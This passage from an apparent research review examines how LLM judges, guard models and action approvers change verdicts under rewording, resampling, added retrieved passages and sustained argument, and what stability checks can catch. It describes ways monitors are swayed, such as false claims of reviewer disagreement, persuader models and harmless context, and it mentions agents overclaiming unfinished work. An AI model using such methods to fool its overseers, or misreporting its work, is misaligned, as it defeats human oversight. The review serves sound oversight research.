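These averages exclude any judge that agreed with itself on fewer than 90 per cent of exact repeats for the task, because a noisy baseline can hide the effect of wording. When Bellibatlu and colleagues also allowed for the likelihood that models from one developer share weaknesses, they could show a loss of more than two points, their threshold for a meaningful effect, only for coherence and factual accuracy. Size did not predict stability among three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

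Nobody independent of the project checked that each pair of instructions requires the same judgement. This matters because one instruction in an earlier version of the benchmark reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which inflated every judge's apparent flip rate. That version also always put the correct candidate first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, an October 2026 study from the freelancing company Upwork, tested each instruction in five wordings, the original from an established evaluation and four model-written paraphrases. Three people compared the wordings in pairs and rated how well they matched in the task they asked the judge to do, giving an average of 76 out of 100. The study tested the five wordings with five judge models on 33 combinations of dataset and question type, for a total of 825 conditions.

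Its results are kappas, which correct for chance agreement, so they are not directly comparable with flip rates. Five runs with a fixed wording and a temperature close to zero gave a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, the average kappa in the main table is 0.40.

The text of the study instead reports that agreement fell to 0.24, without defining the figure. It probably pools verdicts across models as well as wordings. The text gives agreement as 0.21 for yes/no tasks and 0.28 for the others, both lower than most of the corresponding entries in the main table, which treats each model separately. If the 0.24 figure does pool models, it includes disagreements between judges, and 0.40 is the better measure of how rewording affects a single judge.

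Kappa averaged 0.40 but varied widely. Kimi-K2.5 had a kappa of 0.90 when judging whether an answer kept to its source, but 0.15 when judging whether a response was understandable. For comparison, ten people given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. That human baseline is uncertain because Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that often gives a similar value, was only 0.63.

The judges in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* include older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The study also compared GPT-5.1's scores with GPT-4o's, but this doesn't show how newer models respond to rewording, because two models can agree or disagree whether or not either is stable.

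Unstable verdicts don't always lead to unstable averages. When judges scored four models on everyday dialogue, the ranking of the models stayed the same under all five wordings, even though agreement on this type of scoring was low (0.28 across datasets). When they scored the correctness of answers to reading questions, rank positions changed in 43 per cent of comparisons between wordings. Flips that cancel out are tolerable in a benchmark, but not when an overseer is approving actions, because each approval takes effect on its own.

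### Layout, order and meaningless text

*Jagged Judges* also tested edits that carry no information, such as adding a random 64-character string to the judge's instructions with a label telling the judge to ignore it. With the string added, verdicts differed from the baseline in 6.8 per cent of trials on average, only about two points more than when the same input was repeated exactly. The string left Grok-4.1 Reasoning's already high rate almost unchanged but raised Gemini 3 Flash's from 5.3 to 9.9 per cent.

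Another test presented two opposing arguments about an item in both orders. Swapping the order changed 3.7 per cent of verdicts on average, fewer than repetition did. Order had a far larger effect on the small judges in *Will the Judge Flip?*, which had to choose between the answers being swapped. An action approver that rules on one command at a time doesn't have that particular problem.

Dev and colleagues used their library to test how four judges responded to changes in layout, length and wording. They report how often verdicts matched the expected label, so a judge that made the same mistake every time would score badly even though its verdicts never changed. They conclude that layout changes reduce accuracy more than paraphrasing does. On HarmBench, where judges label responses as harmful or not, accuracy was between 50 and 62 per cent after three kinds of layout change and 72 per cent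 after paraphrasing. But on FORTRESS, a set of questions about national security and public safety, accuracy was higher after layout changes, at 73 to 83 per cent, than after paraphrasing, at 58 per cent.

The repeat test further weakens their conclusion. Judges matched the expected label on 68 per cent of unchanged HarmBench items, so paraphrasing did not visibly reduce agreement there. For student essays, which were scored from 1 to 6, they matched it on 37.5 per cent of unchanged essays and 60 per cent of paraphrased ones. Paraphrasing is unlikely to make essays that much easier to grade. Most tests used only ten items, so one item could move a judge's score by ten percentage points, and differences of this size may be due to chance.

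In the library's control test, Dev and colleagues rewrote responses so that the correct verdict changed. The judges gave the new correct verdict only half the time on FORTRESS and 63 per cent of the time on HarmBench. Some of the stability found in other tests may therefore come from judges missing important changes.

### Guard models

How often "safe" turns into "unsafe" matters most for a check that re-tests approvals. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reports separate figures for the two labels. It tests six open guard models, which give each response a safety score from 0 to 1 and label the response safe if the score is above 0.5. The responses were paraphrased, and a flip was counted if any paraphrase received the opposite label from the original.

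Guard models flipped their verdicts on 0.06 to 0.80 per cent of the responses they had scored as confidently safe (0.75 or more), depending on the model. They flipped on 24 to 83 per cent of ambiguous responses and on 36 to 75 per cent of those scored as confidently unsafe (0.25 or less).

A stability check on confident approvals would therefore send fewer than one in a hundred to a reviewer, at least under ordinary paraphrasing. That would keep the reviewer's workload low, but it would also leave nearly all confident approvals in place, including any that are wrong. Most unstable verdicts are refusals or involve ambiguous cases, and a check that re-tests only approvals never examines the refusals.

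The rates for unsafe text are probably too high, because some paraphrases changed the meaning. One rewrite turned "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The rewrite is more innocent, so the guard model may have been right to change its verdict. Pinneri and Louizos used a small language model to filter out bad paraphrases. In a test against human ratings of similarity, only 64 per cent of the pairs the filter accepted met their standard for near-equivalence, although a stricter cut-off could raise the figure above 90 per cent.

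Confident approvals also flipped more often when the rewriting was more drastic. When a model rewrote the responses in styles such as legalese, mock Shakespeare or pirate talk, between 6 and 49 per cent of the confidently safe ones flipped. Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give paraphrases similar scores, which cut the average flip rate under ordinary paraphrasing by 45 to 81 per cent. But under the unusual styles, three of the six models became more likely to flip on text they had scored as confidently safe.

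*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often verdicts change when harmless material is added around the judged text, which itself stays the same. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and puts them into a model's prompt. The researchers ran five guard models at temperature zero on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five Wikipedia passages added to each. The verdict on the request changed in 3 to 24 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and in 10.9 per cent on average. When the guard models judged a response instead, the verdict changed in 5 to 15 per cent of cases, and in 8.4 per cent on average.

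On average, 72 per cent of the changes on requests were from "unsafe" to "safe". These were all mistakes, because every request was harmful. A single passage caused most of the effect, and more passages added little. A model's stability also depended on whether it was judging requests or responses. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate of the five models on requests but the lowest in its family on responses.

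Action approvers face a similar situation, because agents collect a lot of text as they work. If the coding agent has just read a long page of project documentation, the approver may see that page next to the command that deletes the branches. The page doesn't show whether the user authorised the deletion, but it could still change the verdict.

### When someone argues back

Judges change their verdicts far more often when someone disputes them. *Jagged Judges* used four scripted challenges, each repeated for up to ten turns: mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority, and a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed.

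The study's summary gives flip rates of 25 to 71 per cent under "static pushback". That range matches only the false claim about reviewers, on the yes/no tasks, after ten turns. On the first turn, the same claim changed an average of 32 per cent of yes/no verdicts. The other challenges had weaker effects on most tasks, and one changed as few as 2.2 per cent of verdicts on one five-point task. In a harder test, three of the nine models also acted as persuaders. Each argued with every judge, including itself, and adapted its arguments to the judge's replies. Depending on the task, at least one persuader changed the verdict on 62 to 91 per cent of items.

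A claim that three reviewers disagree is new information, even if it is false, and a reasonable judge might give it some weight, so these figures don't measure ordinary stability. They matter if an agent can reply to its approver after a refusal. Stability under harmless edits is a poor guide to how an overseer will respond to such replies. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most stable of the nine models under repetition, trivial edits and reordering combined, but the fourth easiest to sway under sustained pressure.

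### The measurements together

| Source | Overseers and cases | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jagged Judges* | 9 judges, borderline items | Nothing | 1.1–11.7% of verdicts flipped |
| | | Random string added | 2.4–11.8% flipped |
| | | Order of two arguments | 1.9–6.4% flipped |
| | Same judges, yes/no tasks | False claim of disagreement, ten turns | 25–71% flipped, by task |
| Shergadwala | 4 judges, yes/no questions | Nothing | More than 99% agreement |
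| Bellibatlu and colleagues | 25 judges, true or false | Instruction reworded | 10% flipped for the median judge; 5.7 points lost beyond repetition |
| | 25 judges, five-point rating | Instruction reworded | 24% flipped for the median judge; 18.1 points lost beyond repetition |
| *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* | 5 judges, mixed tasks | Nothing, temperature near 0 | Kappa 0.89 |
| | | Nothing, temperature 0.7 | Kappa 0.39 |
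| | | Five wordings, temperature near 0 | Kappa 0.40 |
| Dev and colleagues | 4 judges, yes/no safety labels | Nothing | 68% and 83% matched the expected label |
| | 4 judges, six-point essay scores | Nothing | 37.5% matched the expected score |
| Pinneri and Louizos | 6 guard models, confidently safe text | Response paraphrased | 0.06–0.80% flipped |
| | Ambiguous text | Response paraphrased | 24–83% flipped |
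| | Confidently unsafe text | Response paraphrased | 36–75% flipped |
| She and colleagues | 5 guard models, harmful requests | Five harmless passages added | 3–24% flipped |
| | 5 guard models, responses | Five harmless passages added | 5–15% flipped |

### Why the figures differ so much

How often verdicts change depends heavily on the choice of cases. *Jagged Judges* deliberately used items near the boundary between one verdict and the other. On an ordinary sample for the yes/no version of one safety task, the false claim about reviewers changed 16 per cent of verdicts instead of 29, and the other scripted challenges also changed fewer. That comparison covered arguments and not repetition, but harmless edits probably have less effect on clear cases too. On the original items from this task, the false claim changed 37 per cent of verdicts where the human labellers had split two to one,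 and 27 per cent where they had all agreed. An action approver that mostly sees routine commands should therefore change its verdicts less often than these tests suggest, and mainly on vague requests such as the one to "clean up old branches".

Verdicts on a rating scale can look more or less stable depending on how a study counts changes. On a five-point scale, a judge can change its score without changing its opinion much. Bellibatlu and colleagues counted every change in score, and most were moves of a single point. When they reduced the scale to high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss on coherence fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. *Jagged Judges* counted a change on the five-point scale only if the score moved by at least two points, which made five-point verdicts look steadier than yes/no verdicts. A first expression of mild doubt flipped 0.5 per cent of the five-point verdicts and 14 per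 cent of the yes/no verdicts.

Researchers also count flips over different numbers of attempts. The repetition figures from *Jagged Judges* are shares of individual trials, whereas Pinneri and Louizos counted a response as flipped if even one paraphrase changed its label. If each attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance of a flip, 18 per cent of cases would flip at least once in ten attempts. Pinneri and Louizos's method is closer to a strict stability check, which escalates a case after a single refusal.

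Some of the kappas are low because one answer dominates the verdicts. On one such question of Shergadwala's, repeated verdicts agreed 99.8 per cent of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.523. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to the imbalance, was 0.996. The same effect probably explains why the average kappa on the yes/no questions in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* was only about 0.34, even though the standard wording gave the same verdict as the majority of the five wordings in 94.7 per cent of cases.

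Resampling the same prompt at a higher temperature may change an overseer's verdicts about as much as rewording the prompt does. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* kept the wording fixed and raised the temperature from nearly zero to 0.7, and kappa fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Kappa across five different wordings at a temperature near zero was 0.40. The comparison is rough because the fixed-wording runs used only 100 samples per model. Test results from temperature zero may therefore be a poor guide to how stable an overseer is at a higher setting.

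The software around a model can also change its flip rate. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 directly and then through an agent harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent. The harness gave the model 50 items at a time and offered no control over temperature. Agreement between exact repeats fell from 99.8 to 68.4 per cent on coherence and from 100 to 91 per cent on factual accuracy. Because exact repeats now disagreed much more often, the extra effect of rewording appeared to shrink, from 20.6 points to 12.4 on coherence, although the verdicts had become less stable overall. Anyone who plans to use a stability check on an action approver should measure the approver's flip rate on its own requests, with the temperature and surrounding software it will have in use.

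## Does a changed verdict mean a wrong one?

Verdicts that change are wrong more often than verdicts that hold, but a stability check misses any mistake that the overseer repeats every time. The check's value therefore depends on how many wrong approvals are unstable and how many right ones are.

### Are unstable verdicts wrong more often?

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested this on judges that choose the better of two answers. Their method, Simulated Annotators, varies the examples in the judge's prompt:

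1. Take five human annotators and five comparisons that each of them has already made.
2. Show the judge one annotator's comparisons as examples, followed by the new pair of answers. Record the probability that the judge gives to each answer.
3. Repeat this with the other four annotators' examples and average the probabilities. The answer with the higher average wins, and that average is the judge's confidence.

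The confidence is low when different examples lead the judge to different answers. Jung and colleagues counted a verdict as right if it matched the preference of most human annotators. For comparison, they used the probability the judge assigned to its verdict in a single query without examples.

With GPT-4-turbo as the judge on AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat assistants, calibration error fell from 0.217 to 0.095 and AUROC rose from 0.642 to 0.723. When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' preferences with random ones, calibration error was still only 0.113 and AUROC was still 0.705. Most of the gain therefore came from varying the prompt and averaging the results rather than from imitating real people.

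The results were less encouraging on a second dataset, TL;DR, a set of summaries. Random preferences again cut the calibration error, from 0.196 to 0.079, but barely raised AUROC, from 0.731 to 0.734. Real preferences raised AUROC to 0.755. Varying the prompt made the judge less overconfident on these summaries but did little to separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones, and a stability check depends on that separation.

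*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested Simulated Annotators on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, with three sets of human preferences. Simulated Annotators had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.69, and the probability from a single query did better in all six comparisons, at 0.66 to 0.74. One likely reason the original result was different is that Badshah and colleagues counted the five simulated annotators' votes, which gives a coarser score than the averaged probabilities Jung and colleagues used.

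Badshah and colleagues also measured how well swapping the two answers detects errors, using four judges of up to 70 billion parameters. Whether the verdict stayed the same after the swap predicted whether it was right with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.77, clearly better than chance. But the judge's probability from a single query did at least as well in all 12 combinations of judge and dataset. The comparison is slightly uneven, because combining the two orders also changes some of the final verdicts. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders worked best, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.82.

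Recording only whether a verdict changed therefore throws away useful information. But a builder may have no choice, because *Jagged Judges* points out that many providers of leading models no longer reveal these probabilities. Asking the judge to state its confidence is a poor substitute. In Badshah and colleagues' tests, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.50, no better than guessing.

### Tests on newer models

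In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions with known answers, most of them from professional exams. Despite the title, the models answered the questions and didn't judge other models' work. The researchers changed each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text, and made three versions for each kind of change.

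For each question and kind of change, they scored how well the original answer and the three new ones agreed, from 0 (all different) to 1 (all the same). They called an answer consistent if the score was at least 0.8. Of the inconsistent answers, 34 per cent were wrong, compared with 5.8 per cent of the consistent ones. The odds of an error were 8.2 times as high for inconsistent answers.

So instability was a strong warning sign, although two-thirds of the inconsistent answers were right. The 23,170 observations come from only 800 questions, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent observations would be.

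A changed verdict can be a much weaker warning of error when the questions are too hard for the model. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 graduate students drew 50 samples per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. In every test, how often a model agreed with itself correlated positively with whether its majority answer was correct, but the rank correlations ranged from only 0.20 to 0.59.

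Agreement between samples was the weakest sign of a correct answer in GPT-4.1, the largest model in the family. Its majority answer was wrong on 52 per cent of the GPQA results, and still wrong on 48 per cent of those where at least 80 per cent of its samples agreed. Accepting only those answers would have discarded nearly a quarter of the results. Agreement was more informative in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini when it reasoned step by step, where the same threshold lowered the error rate from 42 to 28 per cent. These are 2025 models, but Ding found similar overconfidence in a smaller exploratory check that included Claude Opus 4.7.

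### Comparing overseers by their stability

Stability also varies between overseers, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives some support for picking the most stable one. Across eight judges on one dataset, accuracy had a correlation of −0.957 with the rate at which verdicts flipped after a change of order, so judges that flipped less tended to be more accurate. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, flipped 32 per cent of its verdicts, and the MiniMax models flipped between 12 and 15 per cent.

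*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found the opposite relationship. In a medical case study, models that applied concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark performance. A model that applies its concepts consistently will do so even when a concept is mistaken.

Neither result shows which individual verdicts are wrong. If an overseer's answer to a yes/no question flips, one of the two verdicts was wrong, but the flip doesn't show which. *Jagged Judges* compared changed verdicts with the correct labels where it had them. When a scripted challenge changed a judge's verdict, 56 to 63 per cent of the changes moved away from the correct label. When another model adapted its arguments to the judge's replies, the figure was 70 per cent. Arguments differ from harmless edits, but the result is a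 good reason to escalate an unstable case instead of adopting the newer verdict.

### Errors that never change

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, gave a formal definition of a mistake that repetition cannot expose. Let *r* be the answer a model gives at temperature zero, and let *r*₁, …, *r*ₖ be further answers drawn with some randomness. The answer *r* is a self-consistent error if it is wrong and

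*r*₁ ≡ *r*₂ ≡ … ≡ *r*ₖ ≡ *r*

where ≡ means that two answers have the same meaning. Tan and colleagues used 15 random samples at a temperature of 0.5. If even one of the 15 differed, they called the error inconsistent.

They then tested how well semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning, separates wrong answers from right ones. They used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and questions from TriviaQA and the science dataset SciQ. AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors.

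The collapse follows largely from the definition of a self-consistent error. These errors don't vary, so their entropy is zero, while some correct answers do vary and have higher entropy. The wrong answers therefore tend to look more trustworthy under this measure, which is why its AUROC can fall below 0.5.

Other methods were also weak, though less so. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent ones. Classifiers that read the model's internal activations did best among the methods using only that model, at 0.69 to 0.86. So the error often leaves some trace that repeated answers don't reveal. Adding a different model's activations helped further, which is relevant to whether a check should use more than one model.

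Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Larger models therefore made fewer errors in total, but resampling would miss a greater share of them. If the same holds for overseers, a stability check will catch a smaller share of errors as the overseer improves.

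Those models are now old, but Zhang and colleagues found that stable errors are still common in much newer ones. Of the wrong answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 60 per cent were stable. The share was 48 per cent on the easier level of an exam for financial analysts, 58 per cent on the harder level, and 83 per cent on questions that required a calculation from financial tables. These figures cover many kinds of rewording, whereas Tan and colleagues only drew new samples.

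Raising the threshold from the usual 0.8 to a perfect score reduced consistent errors only slightly, from 5.24 to 5.05 per cent of all observations. In 78 per cent of the consistent errors, every altered version produced the same wrong answer.

Ganesh and Shokri (2026) similarly found in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that methods for spotting false statements by language models detect whether an answer is consistent, not whether it is correct.

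### A judge that repeats its bias

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, looked for the same problem in judges. They collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 models on three benchmarks, always at temperature zero. In one test, they gave a judge the same pair of answers three to five times. In another, they presented each pair in both orders and measured how far one position's share of wins was from one half. An unbiased judge would score 0.

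Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges for self-agreement and position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement, at 0.992, and also the strongest position bias, at 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and 0.125. If a judge prefers whichever answer comes first, asking it again with the answers in the same order gives the same verdict, which makes the verdict look more reliable than it is.

Norman and colleagues set limits in advance of 0.95 for agreement and 0.10 for bias, and only these two of the 16 judges exceeded both. The results show that a very repeatable judge can be badly biased, but not that repeatable judges usually are. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also highly repeatable (0.977) but had little position bias (0.038), and it agreed with the human labels on MT-Bench more than any other judge did.

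The size of the bias is less certain. Norman and colleagues report a position bias of 0.057 for Llama 3.3 70B, but they also report that it reversed only 7.7 per cent of its verdicts on the same benchmark when the order changed. If every verdict named a winner, a judge with that bias would have to reverse at least 11 per cent. Ties may explain the difference. Norman and colleagues also switched off reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, so those judges may behave differently in ordinary use.

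*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats chance variation within a judge and systematic bias as separate parts of reliability. More samples give a better estimate of chance variation but don't reduce the bias. The right perturbation, in this case swapping the order, would expose a position bias, but that swap would not expose an approver's settled belief that "clean up" includes the shared server.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, test a judge's stability separately from its agreement with people. They first check whether its scores stay stable when the prompt changes slightly. They compare the scores with people's only if the judge passes, since unstable scores would not be worth comparing.

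### What the check does to the error rate

Suppose an approver issues 1,000 approvals, of which 50 are wrong. Under the stability check, 20 of the wrong approvals flip and 30 never do. Of the 950 right approvals, 5 per cent flip, which is about 48.

The check escalates about 68 approvals and accepts the other 932. It still accepts the 30 stable mistakes, so the error rate among accepted approvals falls from 5 per cent to 3.2 per cent. About 30 per cent of the escalated approvals are wrong. Unstable approvals are therefore much more likely to be wrong than stable ones, but most of them are still right, and the check misses most of the mistakes.

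More generally, let *e* be the share of approvals that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong approvals that never flip, and *f* the share of right approvals that flip. Then:

error rate among accepted approvals = *es* / [*es* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

The effect is easier to see in terms of odds, meaning the number of wrong approvals for each right one:

odds after the check = odds before the check × *s* / (1 − *f*)

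In the example, the multiplier is 0.6 / 0.95, or 0.63. The check lowers the error rate only if *s* is smaller than 1 − *f*, meaning wrong approvals flip more often than right ones. The table changes one input at a time. The last row uses the figures from Zhang and colleagues' finance questions, with answers in place of approvals.

| Per 1,000 approvals | Wrong at the start | Wrong ones that never flip | Right ones that flip | Escalated | Share of escalated that are wrong | Error rate among accepted |
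|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 50 | 60% | 5% | 68 | 30% | 3.2% |
| Few errors are stable | 50 | 20% | 5% | 88 | 46% | 1.1% |
| Most errors are stable | 50 | 90% | 5% | 53 | 10% | 4.7% |
| Right approvals flip more often | 50 | 60% | 20% | 210 | 10% | 3.8% |
| Right and wrong approvals flip equally often | 50 | 60% | 40% | 400 | 5% | 5.0% |
| Errors are rare | 5 | 60% | 5% | 52 | 4% | 0.3% |
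| Zhang and colleagues | 87 | 60% | 7% | 103 | 34% | 5.8% |

The share of stable errors affects the result most. In the starting example, preventing every needless flip would save the reviewer about 48 cases but only lower the error rate from 3.2 to 3.1 per cent. Reducing the stable errors from 30 to 10 would lower it to 1.1 per cent.

If right and wrong approvals flip equally often, the check sends 400 cases to a reviewer and leaves the error rate unchanged, just as escalating 400 cases at random would. If errors are rare, the check still removes 40 per cent of them, but the reviewer finds only about one mistake in every 26 escalated cases.

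The check also can't catch more wrong approvals than there are flips. At the highest rate that Pinneri and Louizos found for paraphrases of confidently safe text, only 8 of 1,000 approvals would flip. If 50 of those approvals were wrong, the check would miss at least 42 of them.

Estimating *s* and *f* for a particular overseer requires labelled cases. Someone must decide which approvals in a sample were wrong, run the check on the whole sample, and count the flips among the right and wrong approvals separately. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar test before anyone relies on consistency in a new field. The sample must include enough wrong approvals, since three mistakes are far too few to estimate how many mistakes are stable. The values also depend on the check, since more queries make both right and wrong approvals more likely to flip.

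### What if there is no right verdict?

This arithmetic assumes that every verdict is either right or wrong. Someone might object that unstable verdicts often mark contested cases, where informed people disagree and the overseer could reasonably give either verdict. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) makes the related point that researchers testing judges usually combine several people's ratings into a single correct label, even when the item or the criteria allow more than one correct rating. A judge that gives the less popular of two defensible answers then counts as wrong.

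Several results support the reply. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human opinions on pairs of chatbot answers. On average, 90 per cent of annotators sided with the majority where the method was confident enough to give a verdict, compared with 82 per cent where it abstained. Answer length and overlap in wording did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the method seems to have picked up real disagreement.

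*Jagged Judges* found a similar pattern with models instead of people. When pressured, the nine judges were most likely to change their verdicts on items they had disagreed about from the start. The study suggests that such items may be ambiguous and hard to label with confidence.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested how consistently a newer judge, Claude Opus 4.8, classified 774 reports from agents that had left part of their work undone. The judge decided whether each report admitted this, left it out or explicitly claimed otherwise. It classified each report eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1 per cent of cases. The disagreements were concentrated on whether a report made an explicit false claim or was merely misleading, and people might also disagree about that.

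Still, disagreement among people explains only part of the instability. In Jung and colleagues' data, about four in five annotators agreed even on the pairs where the method abstained, so many of those pairs had a fairly clear answer that the judge was unsure of. Zhang and colleagues used questions with definite answers, so the inconsistency they found came from the models.

### Separating ignorance from disagreement

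A contested case and a case the judge doesn't understand can produce the same split in its verdicts, but they call for different responses. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tries to tell them apart. The judge predicts how a group of experts would divide over a case, and a statistical model estimates how far to trust that prediction. The estimate draws on labels that experts have already supplied. Lail then splits the uncertainty about the next expert's label into two parts:

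total uncertainty = expected disagreement among the experts + ignorance about where the experts stand

Suppose the judge knows that experts split evenly on a case. The total uncertainty is high, but all of it comes from the experts' disagreement, so the judge would learn nothing from another expert's opinion. If the judge has no idea what the experts think, the total uncertainty may be just as high, but the judge would learn a lot from a few opinions.

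Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had said whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The judge, GPT-5.6-terra, predicted how their answers were split. Lail compared ways to choose which tenth of the pairs should get another label. Choosing by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error from the estimates, compared with 8.2 for total uncertainty.

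The evidence for separating the two is weaker than that gap suggests. A much simpler rule, choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far, removed 14.3 units. The judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the pairs, so the experiment could not show whether the method identifies cases that are unusually unfamiliar to a judge.

The tests did expose another weakness in stated confidence. In a separate experiment, the judge predicted the rolls of 500 weighted dice from written descriptions. Its average stated confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the weighting, but only 15 when the description gave almost complete information and the judge's predictions were nearly perfect.

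For a benchmark, Lail's distinction is a reason not to spend experts' time on cases that will stay contested. The distinction matters less for an action approver, which has to allow or block a command even when people disagree about it. If five experienced programmers would split over whether "clean up old branches" covers the shared server, asking a sixth won't settle what the user meant, but the user can explain it in a sentence. Detecting an unstable approval is useful in that case even if nobody could call the approval wrong, because the approver was about to decide by chance and the deletion may be impossible to undo.

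## Is it better to vary the wording, the sample or the model?

Five approvals from one model are weaker evidence than five approvals from unrelated reviewers, because any systematic error in the model can affect all five. Resampling helps with random errors. Changing the wording or the model can expose other errors, but different models also share many mistakes.

### Why repeated checks are not independent

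Suppose an approver wrongly allows harmful requests on 10 per cent of queries. If it errs independently on each query, with a one in ten chance of allowing any harmful request, five queries in a row will all approve a given request only 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent, of the time. If it instead always allows the same tenth of harmful requests and never allows the others, 10 per cent will get through however many times someone asks.

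Most approvers probably fall between these extremes. Let *p* be the chance that the approver allows a particular harmful request on one query. The chance that it allows the request on all *n* queries is then *p*ⁿ. Since *p* differs between requests, the share of harmful requests allowed every time is the average of *p*ⁿ, which is larger than the *n*th power of the average *p*.

The Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, gives a simple formula for that average. If *p* follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, then

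*S*(*n*) = α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + *n* − 1)/(α + β + *n* − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next query approves, given that all the earlier ones did. Beta(0.1, 0.9) has an average of 10 per cent. Under this curve, the approver allows about 62 per cent of harmful requests less than once in a hundred queries, but allows about 8 per cent of them more often than not. Five queries give

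*S*(5) = 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.70 × 0.775 × 0.82 = 0.024

Of all harmful requests, 2.4 per cent get through all five queries, about 2,400 times as many as if the queries' errors were independent. The first query stops 90 per cent of harmful requests, but the fifth stops only 18 per cent of those that reach it.

The correlation between two verdicts on the same request is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1), which here is 0.5. In the table, the average stays at 10 per cent while the correlation varies.

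| Correlation | Survive 2 queries | Survive 5 | Survive 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.001% | 0.00000001% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.95 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.8% |

The last two rows are realistic for some judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated the correlation by sampling the same judge repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. These figures cover all of a judge's errors, so the correlation for false approvals alone could differ.

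The same study used the Beta model to predict the accuracy of majority votes. These predictions were typically off by less than one percentage point, whereas predictions that treated the votes as independent were off by eight or nine. The smallest Qwen3 judge was 46.3 per cent accurate with one vote, 47.5 per cent with three and 48.2 per cent with five.

Even the Beta model may be too optimistic, because it has survival falling towards zero as the number of queries grows. If an approver allows some harmful requests every time, as in the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues defined, survival can't fall below the share of harmful requests that it always allows.

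### What spreading the queries can achieve

Suppose an approver allows the branch deletion 95 per cent of the time under half of the available wordings, and 25 per cent of the time under the other half. If a builder picks one wording at random and uses it for five queries, the chance that all five return approval is 39 per cent, the average of 0.95⁵ and 0.25⁵. If the builder picks a new wording at random for each query, the chance of approval is 60 per cent each time, and the chance that all five return approval is only 8 per cent (0.6⁵).

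The same reasoning applies to any set of wordings or models. On average, spreading the queries across the set never lets through more wrong approvals than repeating one member picked at random. The benefit is large when the members disagree about a case and zero when they all treat it alike.

Spreading the queries also makes correct approvals less likely to survive, so more harmless actions go to a reviewer. A builder who knows which wording or model is best may do better by repeating that one. In the example, five queries under one of the stricter wordings would let the deletion through only 0.1 per cent of the time.

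### Rewording compared with resampling

Rewording often produces variation that repetition doesn't. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score a robot's progress from images. When the same model received the same input ten times, its scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09. Across paraphrases of the instruction, the average was 0.52. This shows that the scores depend on wording, but not that rewording finds more errors.

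*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) gives the most direct comparison between varying a prompt and repeating it. Two open models checked proofs with either 12 different prompts or the best single prompt repeated 12 times. The different prompts did better, even though the researchers chose the repeated prompt's voting threshold after seeing which one worked best. The 12 prompts used different strategies for checking a proof, so they varied more than paraphrases do. Merging them into one long prompt gave no clear benefit over the basic prompt.

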